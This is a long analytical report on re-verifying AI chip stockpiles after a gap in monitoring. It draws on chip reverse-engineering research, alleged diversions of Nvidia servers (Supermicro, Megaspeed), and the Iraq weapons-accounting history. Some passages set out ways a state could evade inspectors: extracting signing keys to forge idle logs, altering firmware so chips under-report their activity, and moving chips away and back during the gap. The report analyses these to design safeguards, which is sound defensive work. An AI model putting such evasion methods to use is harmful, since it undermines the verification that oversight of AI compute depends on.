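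Copying a chip's firmware, keys or layout leaves different amounts of evidence. Someone may be able to read firmware through the chip's ordinary connections, or from a separate memory chip beside it, without damaging anything. Engineers who probe a circuit directly to extract a key are likely to damage it, but they can sometimes extract secrets by measuring a working chip from outside, for instance by tracking its power use. The layout is much harder to copy without leaving evidence.

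### Copying a layout by taking a chip apart

*SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 papers on recovering and analysing hardware designs. A chip's transistors lie beneath a stack of metal wiring layers. To recover the design, engineers remove the packaging and strip away the layers one at a time, imaging each with an electron microscope. Software joins the images, identifies the components and produces a netlist, a list of the components and their connections. Engineers often first cut through one chip to see how thick its layers are, so they may destroy more than one unit.

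The equipment costs millions of dollars, and most practical use is in national security and supply-chain checks. Karadağ and colleagues found a widening gap between academic research and modern chips. Only 30 of the papers they reviewed had published tools or data, and they could reproduce the main results of only seven. Published research is therefore a poor guide to what a government laboratory can do, and may well understate it.

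A perfect recount would reveal any missing chips, so a state that had destroyed a few would need an excuse. It could say they had failed in ordinary use, as some chips do. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the state would still have to show inspectors the remains, and a chip with its layers stripped away would look quite different from one that had burned out.

### X-ray images of chip interiors

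X-rays pass through silicon, so they could in principle show a chip's wiring without anyone stripping its layers. In the leading method, ptychography, a beam scans overlapping spots on the chip, a detector records how the X-rays scatter from each spot, and a computer combines the patterns into an image sharper than X-ray lenses can produce. The strongest results come from synchrotrons, large particle accelerators that generate intense X-rays.

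In 2017 a team at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland imaged part of an Intel processor at a resolution of 14.6 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), as they report in *High-resolution non-destructive three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits*. According to *SLS-2*, the region was only about 10 micrometres across, roughly a tenth of the width of a human hair. The team had to cut it out of the chip first.

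Two years later they mounted a whole chip, as the Paul Scherrer Institute's *3D imaging for planar samples with zooming* describes. The only preparation was to polish the silicon base down to 20 micrometres, according to the magazine Electronic Device Failure Analysis. *Chip Scan* (Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues, 2020) reports that a coarse overview took 30 hours and a detailed view of a much smaller area took 60.

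The team's best resolution so far is 4 nanometres, on a modern commercial chip. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* shows that the team again cut out a tiny sample, less than 5 micrometres across. According to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024), the scan took 40 hours, which the upgraded Swiss synchrotron could in theory reduce to one.

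Ordinary X-ray tomography, which combines X-ray pictures taken from several angles, does not need a synchrotron, though laboratory images are less sharp. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, used it with a modified electron microscope at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A scan that had taken about 240 hours with their previous detector took just over 10, and they calculated that under two hours would have been enough for similar quality. Their sample came from a type of chip more than 20 years old, and they had thinned it from both sides. In November 2026, *BeST* described a ptychography experiment at a German synchrotron on a microcontroller, a small control chip, of an older generation that had been thinned from the back.

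| Scan | Chip generation | Resolution | Area covered | Time | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, overview | 16 nm | 500 nm | 300 × 300 µm | 30 hours | Silicon polished to 20 µm |
| 2019, detail | 16 nm | 19 nm | Circle 40 µm across | 60 hours | Silicon polished to 20 µm |
| 2024 | 7 nm | 4 nm | Under 5 µm across | 40 hours | Sample cut out |
| 2026, laboratory | 130 nm | 75–80 nm | About 25 × 10 µm | Just over 10 hours | Thinned from both sides |

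Researchers often call these methods non-destructive, which can mislead a reader interested in custody. *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (2022) uses the term to mean that researchers can repeat the measurement on the same sample, but the chip stops working during preparation.

In *The Naked Chip*, Levi and Aeppli (2022), two of the Swiss method's developers, claimed that the method could reveal any trade secret. Its resolution partly supports this claim, but its speed does not. An Nvidia H100 covers about 800 square millimetres, and one instrument working at the rate of the detailed 2019 scan would need more than 4,000 years to image all of it. Imaging it at 4 nanometres would take at least as long, even if each sample took only an hour.

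Someone copying an H100 could skip most of its area, because the chip contains more than a hundred copies of the same processing unit. Even if scanning a twentieth of the chip were enough, it would take over 200 years at the 2019 rate. Better equipment would help more. Holler and colleagues predicted that with 10,000 times as much usable X-ray light, they could scan a square millimetre at 50 nanometres in under 30 hours. At 30 hours per square millimetre, a whole H100 would take just under three years, and the image would still be too coarse to show its finest wires.

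In 2025 the Swiss researchers wrote that such methods were still too slow for large-scale chip inspection, and proposed ways to speed them up (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*). So a state using published methods could not X-ray an entire AI chip during a six-week gap. It could image small parts of interest, perhaps after thinning the silicon. If it put the thinned chip back in its housing, the serial number would still be genuine, and inspectors might have to run or open the chip to notice the difference.

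| What someone copies | Evidence on the unit | Can anyone repair the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Layout, by stripping the chip | The chip is destroyed | No |
| Parts of the layout, by X-ray | Thinned silicon or a missing piece | No |
| Firmware | Possibly none | Partly, by fixing flaws with an update |
| Secret key | Damage from direct probing, possibly none from outside measurements | For the future, by replacing the key |

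### How much a copied design is worth

A state that recovered a chip's complete layout would still need a factory able to make the chip. The layout shows where the wires run but leaves out much of what a manufacturer knows about materials, temperatures and avoiding defects. Engineers also design a chip for one manufacturer's process, and moving it to another means redoing much of the design. A state without advanced manufacturing would gain little for years. Even a state with a suitable factory would have to analyse billions of transistors, prepare the design for production, and make and test the first chips.

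The stored chips may also be a poor source for a design. A state could buy a chip of the same model and take it apart in its own laboratory. A thief who broke into the computers of a chip's designer or manufacturer might get the original design files, with labels and explanations that a netlist lacks. A monitoring gap adds substantially to the risk only if the state has no easier way to get that chip, for instance because the model is new and has never been sold openly.

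The EP-3 investigators reasoned the same way. They judged that the aircraft's radar-listening equipment would not advance Chinese technology, because China could already use the same techniques. All the encryption devices left aboard had already been compromised, though not directly to China, and parts of one type had turned up on internet auction sites.

Chip designs normally lose value quickly because better ones replace them, but an agreement that restricted research into better chips would slow that loss. A design copied early in such an agreement might still be among the best available ten years later. The main protection would be monitoring chip factories and the specialised machines they need.

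An estimate of how fast a state could train a prohibited model over the next few months can leave out copied chip designs, because no chips made from them would arrive in time. Over ten years, copied designs could matter as much as a hidden stock of chips. A recount does not help with either estimate, because inspectors could find every original chip and still not know who has the designs.

### Copied keys and chips that nobody touched

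A copied key could cause trouble much sooner. The designers of the EP-3's encryption equipment assumed that an enemy would eventually capture some of it, so they made secrecy depend on the key, a stream of random numbers that users normally changed every day. The crew threw most of the keys and codebooks into the sea and tore up the rest by hand, but American experts showed that they could reconstruct key material from similar scraps.

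The United States replaced all but one of the exposed keys within 15 hours of the landing. The exception was a worldwide GPS key, which users needed to check that signals were genuine. About 250,000 users shared it, some of them in allied countries, and replacing it took 11 days. During that time China could in principle have sent false signals to receivers that had never been near the aircraft, though the Americans noticed no anomalies.

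AI chips could have the same problem. If a whole product line shares a key, opening one chip would cast doubt on reports from all the others, including chips in countries where monitoring never lapsed. An agreement that relies on signed reports should require a separate key for each chip, so that someone who copies a key can impersonate only that chip. A thief who obtained the manufacturer's master signing key could do damage similar to that from a shared key, without opening any chip.

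New keys protect only messages sent after the change. The U.S. Navy and NSA investigators noted that China could still read American messages from 31 March and 1 April if it had recorded them and pieced together the torn keys. They asked which messages had been sent and learned that there were few, because it was a weekend, and that most were short-lived tactical reports. They based their estimate of the harm on records of the messages, which the United States still had.

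With chips, forgery is the greater danger. Suppose the chips in a store sign a daily log of their activity, and the owner has six weeks alone with them. If the owner can extract the signing keys, it can produce a false log with valid signatures showing that the chips were idle for all six weeks. Signed logs are among the few records that might otherwise show whether the chips ran, so the chance that someone copied the keys also weakens the evidence about how the chips were used.

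Inspectors can replace a key without proving that anyone copied it, and replacing every key after a monitoring gap would probably be much cheaper than investigating each chip. But some keys are built into the hardware, and nobody can change them. The manufacturer could stop accepting reports signed with those keys, though inspectors would then have to identify the chips in person, perhaps from timing fingerprints like those that Tee and Happel measured.

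## AI servers diverted from declared sites, 2024–2026: what a site visit can miss

American officials and companies already send people to check AI chips in person. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China, and buyers in other countries need a licence to send them on to China. To enforce this, the Commerce Department carries out end-use checks, visits to confirm that a buyer still has the goods and uses them as declared. Manufacturers make similar visits to their customers.

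Hardly anyone watches the chips between visits, so in effect a monitoring gap starts on the day of delivery and only occasional short inspections interrupt it. Inspectors also tend to lack a complete register, and they are looking for chips that have permanently left the site. Even so, these checks are the closest thing to practical experience of re-baselining an AI chip inventory.

### The Supermicro-linked prosecution

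In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men linked to Supermicro, an American server manufacturer, with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China without a licence. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia posed as the final customer and bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth of these servers allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. At $30,000 to $45,000 a chip, that would be about 11,000 to 17,000 chips.

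Prosecutors allege that the defendants set out thousands of non-working replica servers for Supermicro's auditors in August 2025, and reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection, when the real servers were already in China.

No court has ruled on any of this. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a Supermicro co-founder and the most senior of the three, has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026). A second defendant was a fugitive when the charges became public. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) notes that Supermicro is not a defendant and says the men deceived the company too. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department that November, the Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 people charged in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, but did not say how many had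 been convicted.

If the allegations are true, the August audit failed to establish that each object on the shelf was a real chip, and even a perfect recount depends on this. A replica with a genuine label still cannot run a program, so inspectors could pick servers at random and switch them on. If half the servers in a warehouse were replicas, the chance that ten picked at random would all start is less than one in a thousand. If only one in a hundred were a replica, inspectors would need to start about 230, as in Baker's checks for missing chips. A warehouse may not have enough power or cooling for this, so an agreement would have to require a place to test chips at every storage site.

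Inspectors would also have to look inside the servers, because a count of boxes, or even of servers, would not show whether the chips had been removed. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* (2025) mentions other schemes in which smugglers took the AI chips out of servers after an inspection.

Some of the most telling evidence in the Supermicro case came from outside the inspections. According to the Department of Justice, surveillance cameras recorded two men preparing the replica servers. Prosecutors also describe messages among the defendants. Supermicro's compliance staff had already held up shipments and ordered audits because the customer's purchases were growing so fast. Inspectors returning to a chip store after a gap in monitoring should ask for the site's own recordings from the days before they arrived, although a careful owner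 would have deleted any incriminating footage.

### Megaspeed's chips in Southeast Asia

The dispute over Megaspeed is harder to judge because nobody has published a full count of its chips. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that split off from a Chinese gaming firm in 2023 and rents out computing power. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, cites press reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, more than any other company in Southeast Asia.

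A Commerce Department official visited a company's data centre in Malaysia in September 2024 and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) explains that this worried officials because some companies show inspectors their chips and then ship them elsewhere. The officials suspected that some of the chips had gone to China but had no conclusive evidence.

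Unopened boxes can also have an innocent explanation. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, later said that servers often sit in boxes for weeks or months before anyone installs them. Buyers would have a reason to leave them packed whether they expect to run the chips or resell them.

In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June its agents checked the company in person with Singaporean police. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that month. But Nvidia continued to reassure the public, telling Tom's Hardware in December 2025 that its visits had found no evidence of diversion and had "confirmed the GPUs are where they are supposed to be".

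Bloomberg's reporting cast doubt on the second claim. According to Crypto News Navigator's summary, Megaspeed had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, more than half of them (at least 68,000) from the recent Blackwell generation. Nvidia's teams had seen only a few thousand of those in the data centres. Nvidia said it had found the others in warehouses and that they had not gone to China, but it would not say whether the number in the warehouses matched the number missing from the data centres.

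Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports two further problems that Bloomberg found. Nvidia had told American officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia had also told officials that its partners had sold Megaspeed 50,000 fewer chips than they actually had.

The second error is more serious than it looks because it was in the baseline. If inspectors had relied on Nvidia's figure, they could have found every chip they expected and closed the case without examining 50,000 others. The manufacturer's sales records are an obvious starting point for a register of AI chips, but here they left out many sales made through other companies. Malaysian trade records also show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 more chips in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped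 all sales and shipments.

| Check | What it established | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce visit, September 2024 | Nvidia equipment was on site, some of it in boxes | Whether it stayed there |
| Nvidia's visits to data centres, 2025 | A working cloud service and a few thousand Blackwell chips | Where the other Blackwell chips were |
| Nvidia's visits to warehouses, 2025 | More hardware in storage, according to Nvidia | How many chips |
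| Malaysian trade records | How many chips entered Malaysia | Where they went afterwards |

Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) quotes the company's statement of 23 December 2025, which said that American officials, Malaysian officials and Nvidia had all inspected its sites over six months, and that there was "no evidence" of illegal transfers. No one has publicly proved otherwise. But inspectors who find nothing suspicious among a few thousand chips learn little about tens of thousands they did not see.

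In November 2026 Megaspeed hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). If this recount accounted for every chip in the trade records, it would rule out a large permanent diversion. But it could not show where the chips had been since 2024, and people who distrust Megaspeed will probably distrust a firm that Megaspeed chose and pays. They would have more reason to accept the result if the Commerce Department supplied the list of serial numbers and watched the count.

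### What Huang told the Senate

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had long said that nobody was smuggling the company's chips into China. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believes people are smuggling computers that contain them (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*, 2026). He blamed a complicated supply chain, in which Nvidia sells chips to computer makers who sell to others. He said the diversion happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

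Huang was more guarded about Megaspeed. He said Nvidia had found no proof that the company had smuggled chips and was still investigating, as is the Justice Department. But he also said Nvidia had come to suspect that Megaspeed was keeping Nvidia's inspectors away from some of the boxes, The Korea Times reports. Nvidia's top lawyer then stopped sales. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang learned of the government's investigation in 2024, the concern about Megaspeed's reluctance arose some time after that year, and sales ended in June 2025.

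So Nvidia already knew of the unopened boxes when it said in December 2025 that the chips were where they were supposed to be. "No evidence of diversion" could still have been accurate. But saying the chips were in place was justified only if the boxes had been opened on later visits, and Nvidia has not published a count showing that they were. Inspection reports should give both the number of chips examined and the number expected, so that readers can tell which of the two statements is supported.

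Nvidia was also a poor choice of inspector. It was checking a customer that spent billions of dollars on its products, and Huang has admitted to an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive. He says he gave her no sensitive information.

Physical evidence has turned up in one place, a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, to which Bloomberg traced a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips in late November 2026. A rack of this type holds 72 chips. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*, reports that Shuoyao, which had pledged the rack as security for a loan, described its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". Gigabyte, which made the rack, is looking into the reports, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026). Finding the rack in Shanghai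 suggests that restricted chips reached China, but it does not show who sent them. Gigabyte's sales records might show that if they list the serial number and the first buyer.

### Chips that stay put while the customer is elsewhere

A Chinese company can use restricted chips without moving them, by renting time on them over the internet. Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia appear to serve customers in China this way. The New York Times says the arrangement is not necessarily illegal, but can be if the data centre operates on behalf of a Chinese company. Nvidia defends it, saying the export rules were designed to let companies build and run clouds outside the restricted countries.

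Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, names the Chinese technology company Alibaba as a Megaspeed customer. He estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing capacity. An inspector who found every chip in place at every data centre outside China would have detected none of the remote access.

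Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips there. If they finished a model, they could have carried its weights home on the same drives.

Senators from both parties have complained about remote access. At the December hearing, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott listed it alongside smuggling as a way to "evade or outright violate" the controls (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). An agreement on AI would have to address remote access explicitly. If it restricted only where chips are, a state could keep every chip at its declared address and train a prohibited model for a customer abroad. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids this by also monitoring how chips are used, but if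 that monitoring lapses, a recount cannot show what the chips were used for in the meantime.

Remote use gives an investigator one advantage because it involves a second party. A customer who rents chips receives invoices, pays through a bank and sends data across a network, and some of those records may be in another country. A state that uses its own chips in its own building creates far fewer records that outsiders could obtain.

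A finished model can sometimes provide evidence too. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models. Such signs could show what kind of chip a developer used, but not whether the chip was smuggled into China or rented in Malaysia. They would also be no help if a developer kept a prohibited model secret.

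### Estimates of how many chips smugglers have moved

Estimates of chip smuggling differ by a factor of about a thousand, mostly because they measure different things.

C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At $30,000 to $45,000 a chip, those shipments come to about 300 to 450 chips. The group says its findings almost certainly understate the total, because it counted only chips that a document named explicitly.

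Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared two governments' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the same prices, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 70,000 to 110,000 chips. Some of the difference may come from ordinary servers or from goods that the two customs services classified differently, so the estimate is indirect, and it covers only one route.

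*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites the highest estimate, that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China by all routes in 2024 and 2025. That is enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

| Figure | Basis | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| A few hundred chips | Documents that name the chips (C4ADS) | Purchases and shipments found in public records |
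| $510 million of servers | Allegations in one indictment | A few weeks in 2025 |
| About $3 billion | Mismatch between trade records (Juniewicz) | Servers sent through Malaysia, 2024–2025 |
| More than 450,000 chips | An estimate that Tavenner cites | All routes into China, 2024–2025 |

The few hundred documented chips are a poor estimate of the total, since the Supermicro indictment alone describes far more. The trade mismatch is probably the most useful of these figures for anyone designing an agreement, because Juniewicz found it by comparing records that two governments kept separately. At least one government recorded something that the other missed or left out.

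### Chips that leave and return

None of these cases documents an AI chip that left a declared site and later came back. The suspected movement was one-way in all of them, because smugglers make money by selling the chips and export controls involve so few repeat inspections that smugglers have little reason to bring them back. Under an agreement with regular recounts, a state that wanted to avoid detection would have to return the chips, so the rarity of round trips under export controls is weak evidence of how often they would happen under such an agreement.

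A successful round trip would also be hard to document. The counts before and after the trip would match, and the people who knew about it would have strong reasons to keep quiet. Normally the owner would risk a surprise inspection while the chips were away. That risk largely disappears during a monitoring gap, because a host government that has shut inspectors out can wait to readmit them until the chips are back.

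Moving the chips does reduce how much computing they can do. Suppose 1,000 H100-equivalents leave at the start of a six-week gap, and that it takes a week to move and install them and another week to bring them back. They could run for 28 days and do up to 28,000 chip-days of work, compared with 42,000 if they had stayed and run for the whole gap. A week for installation assumes a site with power, cooling and cables ready, so a state would have to prepare well in advance. But the move would keep a month of heavy power use off the storage site's meters.

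If the chips came back, the model weights produced on them would be on somebody's drives elsewhere. The chips might have slight wear that inspectors could measure only under good conditions, or they might show nothing at all. Scratches, dust or worn connectors would suggest that someone had handled them, but an owner could say that staff had cleaned the servers or moved them to another shelf.

Altered firmware would be the most dangerous thing for inspectors to miss, because it could undermine the new baseline as well as hide past activity. A chip with altered firmware might have the right serial number and pass an ordinary test, then under-report its activity once monitoring resumed. Inspectors could not rely on the firmware version the chip reports, since altered firmware could report the expected one. They could use their own equipment to read the memory that stores the firmware and compare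 its contents with the manufacturer's original. On some chips they could instead install a clean copy. As with a suspect key, they could fix the problem without first proving that anyone had tampered with the chip, provided they had the manufacturer's help and the alteration was only in software.

New software would not undo the replacement or addition of a component. To detect such a change, inspectors would have to compare the circuit boards with photographs or X-ray images from before the gap in monitoring, which is practical for a sample but slow for a whole inventory.

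### What location records could show, and who should hold them

Tavenner writes that American policymakers increasingly see location verification as a way to detect smuggling. In one common approach, a trusted server sends a challenge over the internet and times the chip's signed reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies after t milliseconds can be at most 100 × t kilometres away. A reply within 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 200 kilometres of the server. Network delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

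This test would detect a chip on another continent but not one across town. Even Singapore and the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor, where Megaspeed has used data centres, would be hard to tell apart. Someone with a copied key could also answer the challenge from the declared site while the chip was elsewhere.

Stored chips pose a more basic problem because a chip must be switched on and connected to reply. Neither a chip in a locked warehouse nor one at a secret data centre with no outside connection would do so. Inspectors would need a tracker with its own battery, fixed to the server so that nobody could leave the tracker on the shelf and take the server away. The IAEA's active seals come close to this. A seal joining a server to its rack could record a removal even if the cameras and the site's power had failed, as long as the owner could not forge the log during its weeks alone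 with the seal.

Trade records would help only if the chips crossed a border, and even then each record covers a single leg of the journey. In early 2025, Singapore investigated a suspected fraud involving AI servers. Its minister K. Shanmugam could trace the servers to Malaysia, but said of their final destination that "we do not know for certain at this point" (Fortune, 2025). Chips trucked within one country leave traces mainly in gate logs, toll records and traffic cameras, all of which the host government can control.

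Someone other than the chips' owner and the host government should hold the location records. The manufacturer has the technical means, but Nvidia's inaccurate count of Megaspeed's chips shows the risk of relying on a seller. The agreement's technical body would be a better choice. It could run timing servers in several countries and give each side a copy of every reply as it arrived, so that neither could change the record later. It would also need to record when chips stopped replying. If 400 chips stopped on the same night and resumed on the same morning three weeks later, inspectors would not know where the chips had been, but they would know which ones to examine first.

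## Iraq, 1991–2003: unaccounted-for weapons mistaken for hidden ones

Juniewicz estimated chip smuggling by subtracting one government's trade figures from another's. UN inspectors made similar calculations about Iraq's chemical and biological weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, and they never resolved some of the differences. By 2002 American intelligence agencies were treating those differences as a sign of hidden weapons. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles.

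### Material balances and the secret destruction of 1991

In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction and its longer-range missiles under international supervision. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. For each type of weapon, inspectors added up what Iraq had made or imported, then subtracted what it had used, what wartime bombing had destroyed, and what they had found or watched being destroyed. They called the remainder "unaccounted for".

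A remainder of this kind is sensitive to small errors because it is the difference between large numbers. Iraq said it had filled about 70,000 artillery shells with chemical agent, mostly mustard gas, and inspectors could not account for 550 of them, less than 1 percent. *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a working document by UNMOVIC, the body that replaced UNSCOM, records Iraq's explanation that it had based its figures on approximations. That explanation is plausible for a discrepancy this small.

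Some balances came out negative. UNSCOM destroyed more thionyl chloride, an ingredient of several chemical weapons, than Iraq had declared available. Iraq had either understated its supply or measured it badly. Either way, its declarations were a poor basis for calculating how much was unaccounted for.

The worst gaps in the records date from the summer of 1991. Iraq had withheld some weapons from the inspectors. According to Iraqi officials, Hussein Kamal, who ran the weapons industry, ordered staff to get rid of them that July. The staff destroyed bombs, warheads and missiles and poured chemical and biological agents into the ground, with no inspectors present. Iraq said it had also destroyed most of the records. For VX, a nerve agent, it supported this claim with handwritten notes of oral orders to destroy the evidence.

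Inspectors later dug up bomb fragments and found chemical traces at places Iraq pointed out, so Iraq had destroyed at least some of the weapons. But inspectors could not tell from this evidence how much Iraq had destroyed, or when.

### Bombs, anthrax and VX

The largest discrepancy was 6,500 chemical bombs, which would have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent. Iraq had declared that it dropped 19,500 chemical bombs on Iran in the war that ended in 1988, but an Iraqi document showed that it had dropped about 13,000. An UNSCOM inspector found the document in a safe at Iraqi air force headquarters in 1998, but Iraqi officials took it from her, and Iraq handed it over to UNMOVIC more than four years later. Hans Blix, who had led the IAEA during its dispute with North Korea and now headed UNMOVIC, reported the discrepancy to the Security Council on 27 January 2003 in *An Update on Inspection* (Blix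 2003).

The figure of 6,500 bombs is the difference between two Iraqi accounts of the Iran–Iraq War, not a count of bombs that went missing from a depot. Iraq said an officer had compiled one of the accounts in 1995 without data from three airbases, because the bases had been occupied in 1991 and their records destroyed. UNMOVIC was still reviewing that explanation when the 2003 war began.

Iraq declared that it had made about 8,445 litres of anthrax and that in 1991 it had destroyed whatever was left. UNMOVIC thought Iraq had made about 7,000 litres more. Fermenters at two plants could have produced that much in the first two weeks of January 1991, using about 140 kilograms of yeast extract, and Iraq had reported 167 kilograms lost or stolen. UNMOVIC also had information that Iraq had moved about 10,000 litres of anthrax away from its main plant before the Gulf War. It doubted that Iraq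 would have brought the anthrax back for destruction when inspectors might arrive at any moment, and concluded that there was a "strong presumption" that this anthrax had not been destroyed and might still exist.

The argument about production is fairly good. The last step is weaker, because Iraq could have destroyed the anthrax at another place or time and lied about it. UNMOVIC allowed for this possibility when it asked Iraq for proof of any later destruction, but did not account for it in its presumption.

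Iraq admitted to making a total of 3.9 tonnes of VX, and said it had spoiled quickly and staff had disposed of it. Experts whom UNSCOM consulted in 1998 estimated that Iraq had the capacity to make as much as 50 to 100 tonnes before 1991, though of uncertain quality. Inspectors had no evidence that Iraq had used all of that capacity.

In February 2003 Iraq proposed measuring the VX it had poured away. UNMOVIC doubted that anyone could do this accurately, and said the amount was not the main issue. It wanted to know whether the VX had been pure and stable enough to store, which would show how far the programme had advanced. Even an accurate measurement of the amount would not have answered that question.

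### Four years without inspectors

UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998, and inspectors did not return until 27 November 2002. The disputes over bombs, anthrax and VX all predated this gap. The Arms Control Association notes that a UN panel concluded in 1999 that Iraq had lost "the bulk" of its prohibited programmes, though important issues remained.

The four-year absence of inspectors also raised doubts about whether Iraq had resumed its weapons programmes. Iraq had earlier taken only two years to build its main biological weapons plant and produce more than 27,000 litres of agent there, so four years was long enough for significant new production. The effect of the gap is clearest in the nuclear case, where the IAEA had no unresolved disarmament issues at the end of 1998 and had to investigate again only because nobody had monitored Iraq since.

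| Doubt in early 2003 | Period in question | Did the 1998–2002 gap create it? |
|---|---|---|
| 6,500 chemical bombs | 1983–1988 | No |
| Anthrax and VX | Up to 1991 | No |
| New chemical or biological weapons | 1998–2002 | Yes |
| A revived nuclear programme | 1998–2002 | Yes |

UNMOVIC needed different methods for the two sets. It could test Iraq's declarations about the earlier years. But Iraq declared that it had done nothing prohibited during the gap, so inspectors had no list of weapons or factories to check and had to look for signs of activity wherever they might be.

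The inspectors began by re-baselining, their own term for the work. Blix's *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* says they did this at every site they revisited from before 1998. They recorded each building's function and contents, checked equipment that UNSCOM had tagged, attached new seals, took samples and questioned staff. They visited more than 300 sites in 11 weeks. By March they had found no sign of chemical or biological weapons work during the gap in inspections.

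Inspectors did find a prohibited missile, the Al Samoud 2, which Iraq had developed while they were away and had tested to 183 kilometres, beyond the 150-kilometre limit. Iraq had declared the missile, and in March 2003 it was destroying the stock under supervision. Inspectors could establish this violation after the fact because the missiles and test data still existed. They could not determine from site visits in 2003 how many bombs Iraq had dropped in the 1980s.

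### Blix's caution and the American estimate

In January Blix told the Council that UNMOVIC presumed neither that Iraq had prohibited weapons nor that it had none. In February he said of the 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist," but added that the possibility remained open. He repeated the point after the invasion, according to UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003).

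American intelligence agencies had already gone much further in *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, their National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and had resumed making mustard gas and nerve agents. They acknowledged having "little specific information" about the chemical stockpile, but estimated it at probably at least 100 tonnes and possibly as much as 500.

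The estimate was most explicit about missiles. It stated that "gaps in Iraqi accounting" suggested that Saddam Hussein had kept up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles. This is the inference Blix warned against, though "up to" and "suggest" made it more cautious than the judgment on chemical weapons.

### How a ceiling became a floor

The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of an American inquiry led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, explains how analysts reached the estimate of 100 to 500 tonnes. Since 1999, they had put Iraq's stock at 10 to 100 tonnes, based on irregularities in its accounts. They thought Iraq could make another 200 tonnes if it still had the ingredients that inspectors could not account for.

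In October 2002 analysts raised their estimate of Iraq's stockpile, so that 100 tonnes, previously the top of the range, became the bottom. To set the new upper limit, they considered how much Iraq had owned before the Gulf War and how much it could deliver. The new range largely described what Iraq could have had, but the analysts wrote that it probably had at least 100 tonnes. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that no intelligence reporting pointed to a stockpile of that size (conclusion reproduced by OnTheIssues).

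| Date | American assessment of Iraq's chemical agent |
|---|---|
| 1999 to early 2002 | 10 to 100 tonnes, with ingredients for perhaps 200 more |
| October 2002 | Probably at least 100 tonnes, possibly as much as 500 |
| November 2002 | "Almost no information" on size, composition or location |
| January 2003 | Iraq has 100 to 500 tonnes |

By January the claim no longer included the word "probably", although the agencies had written two months earlier that they knew almost nothing about the stockpile. Later reports could likewise present Iran Watch's assumed surplus of centrifuges as fact.

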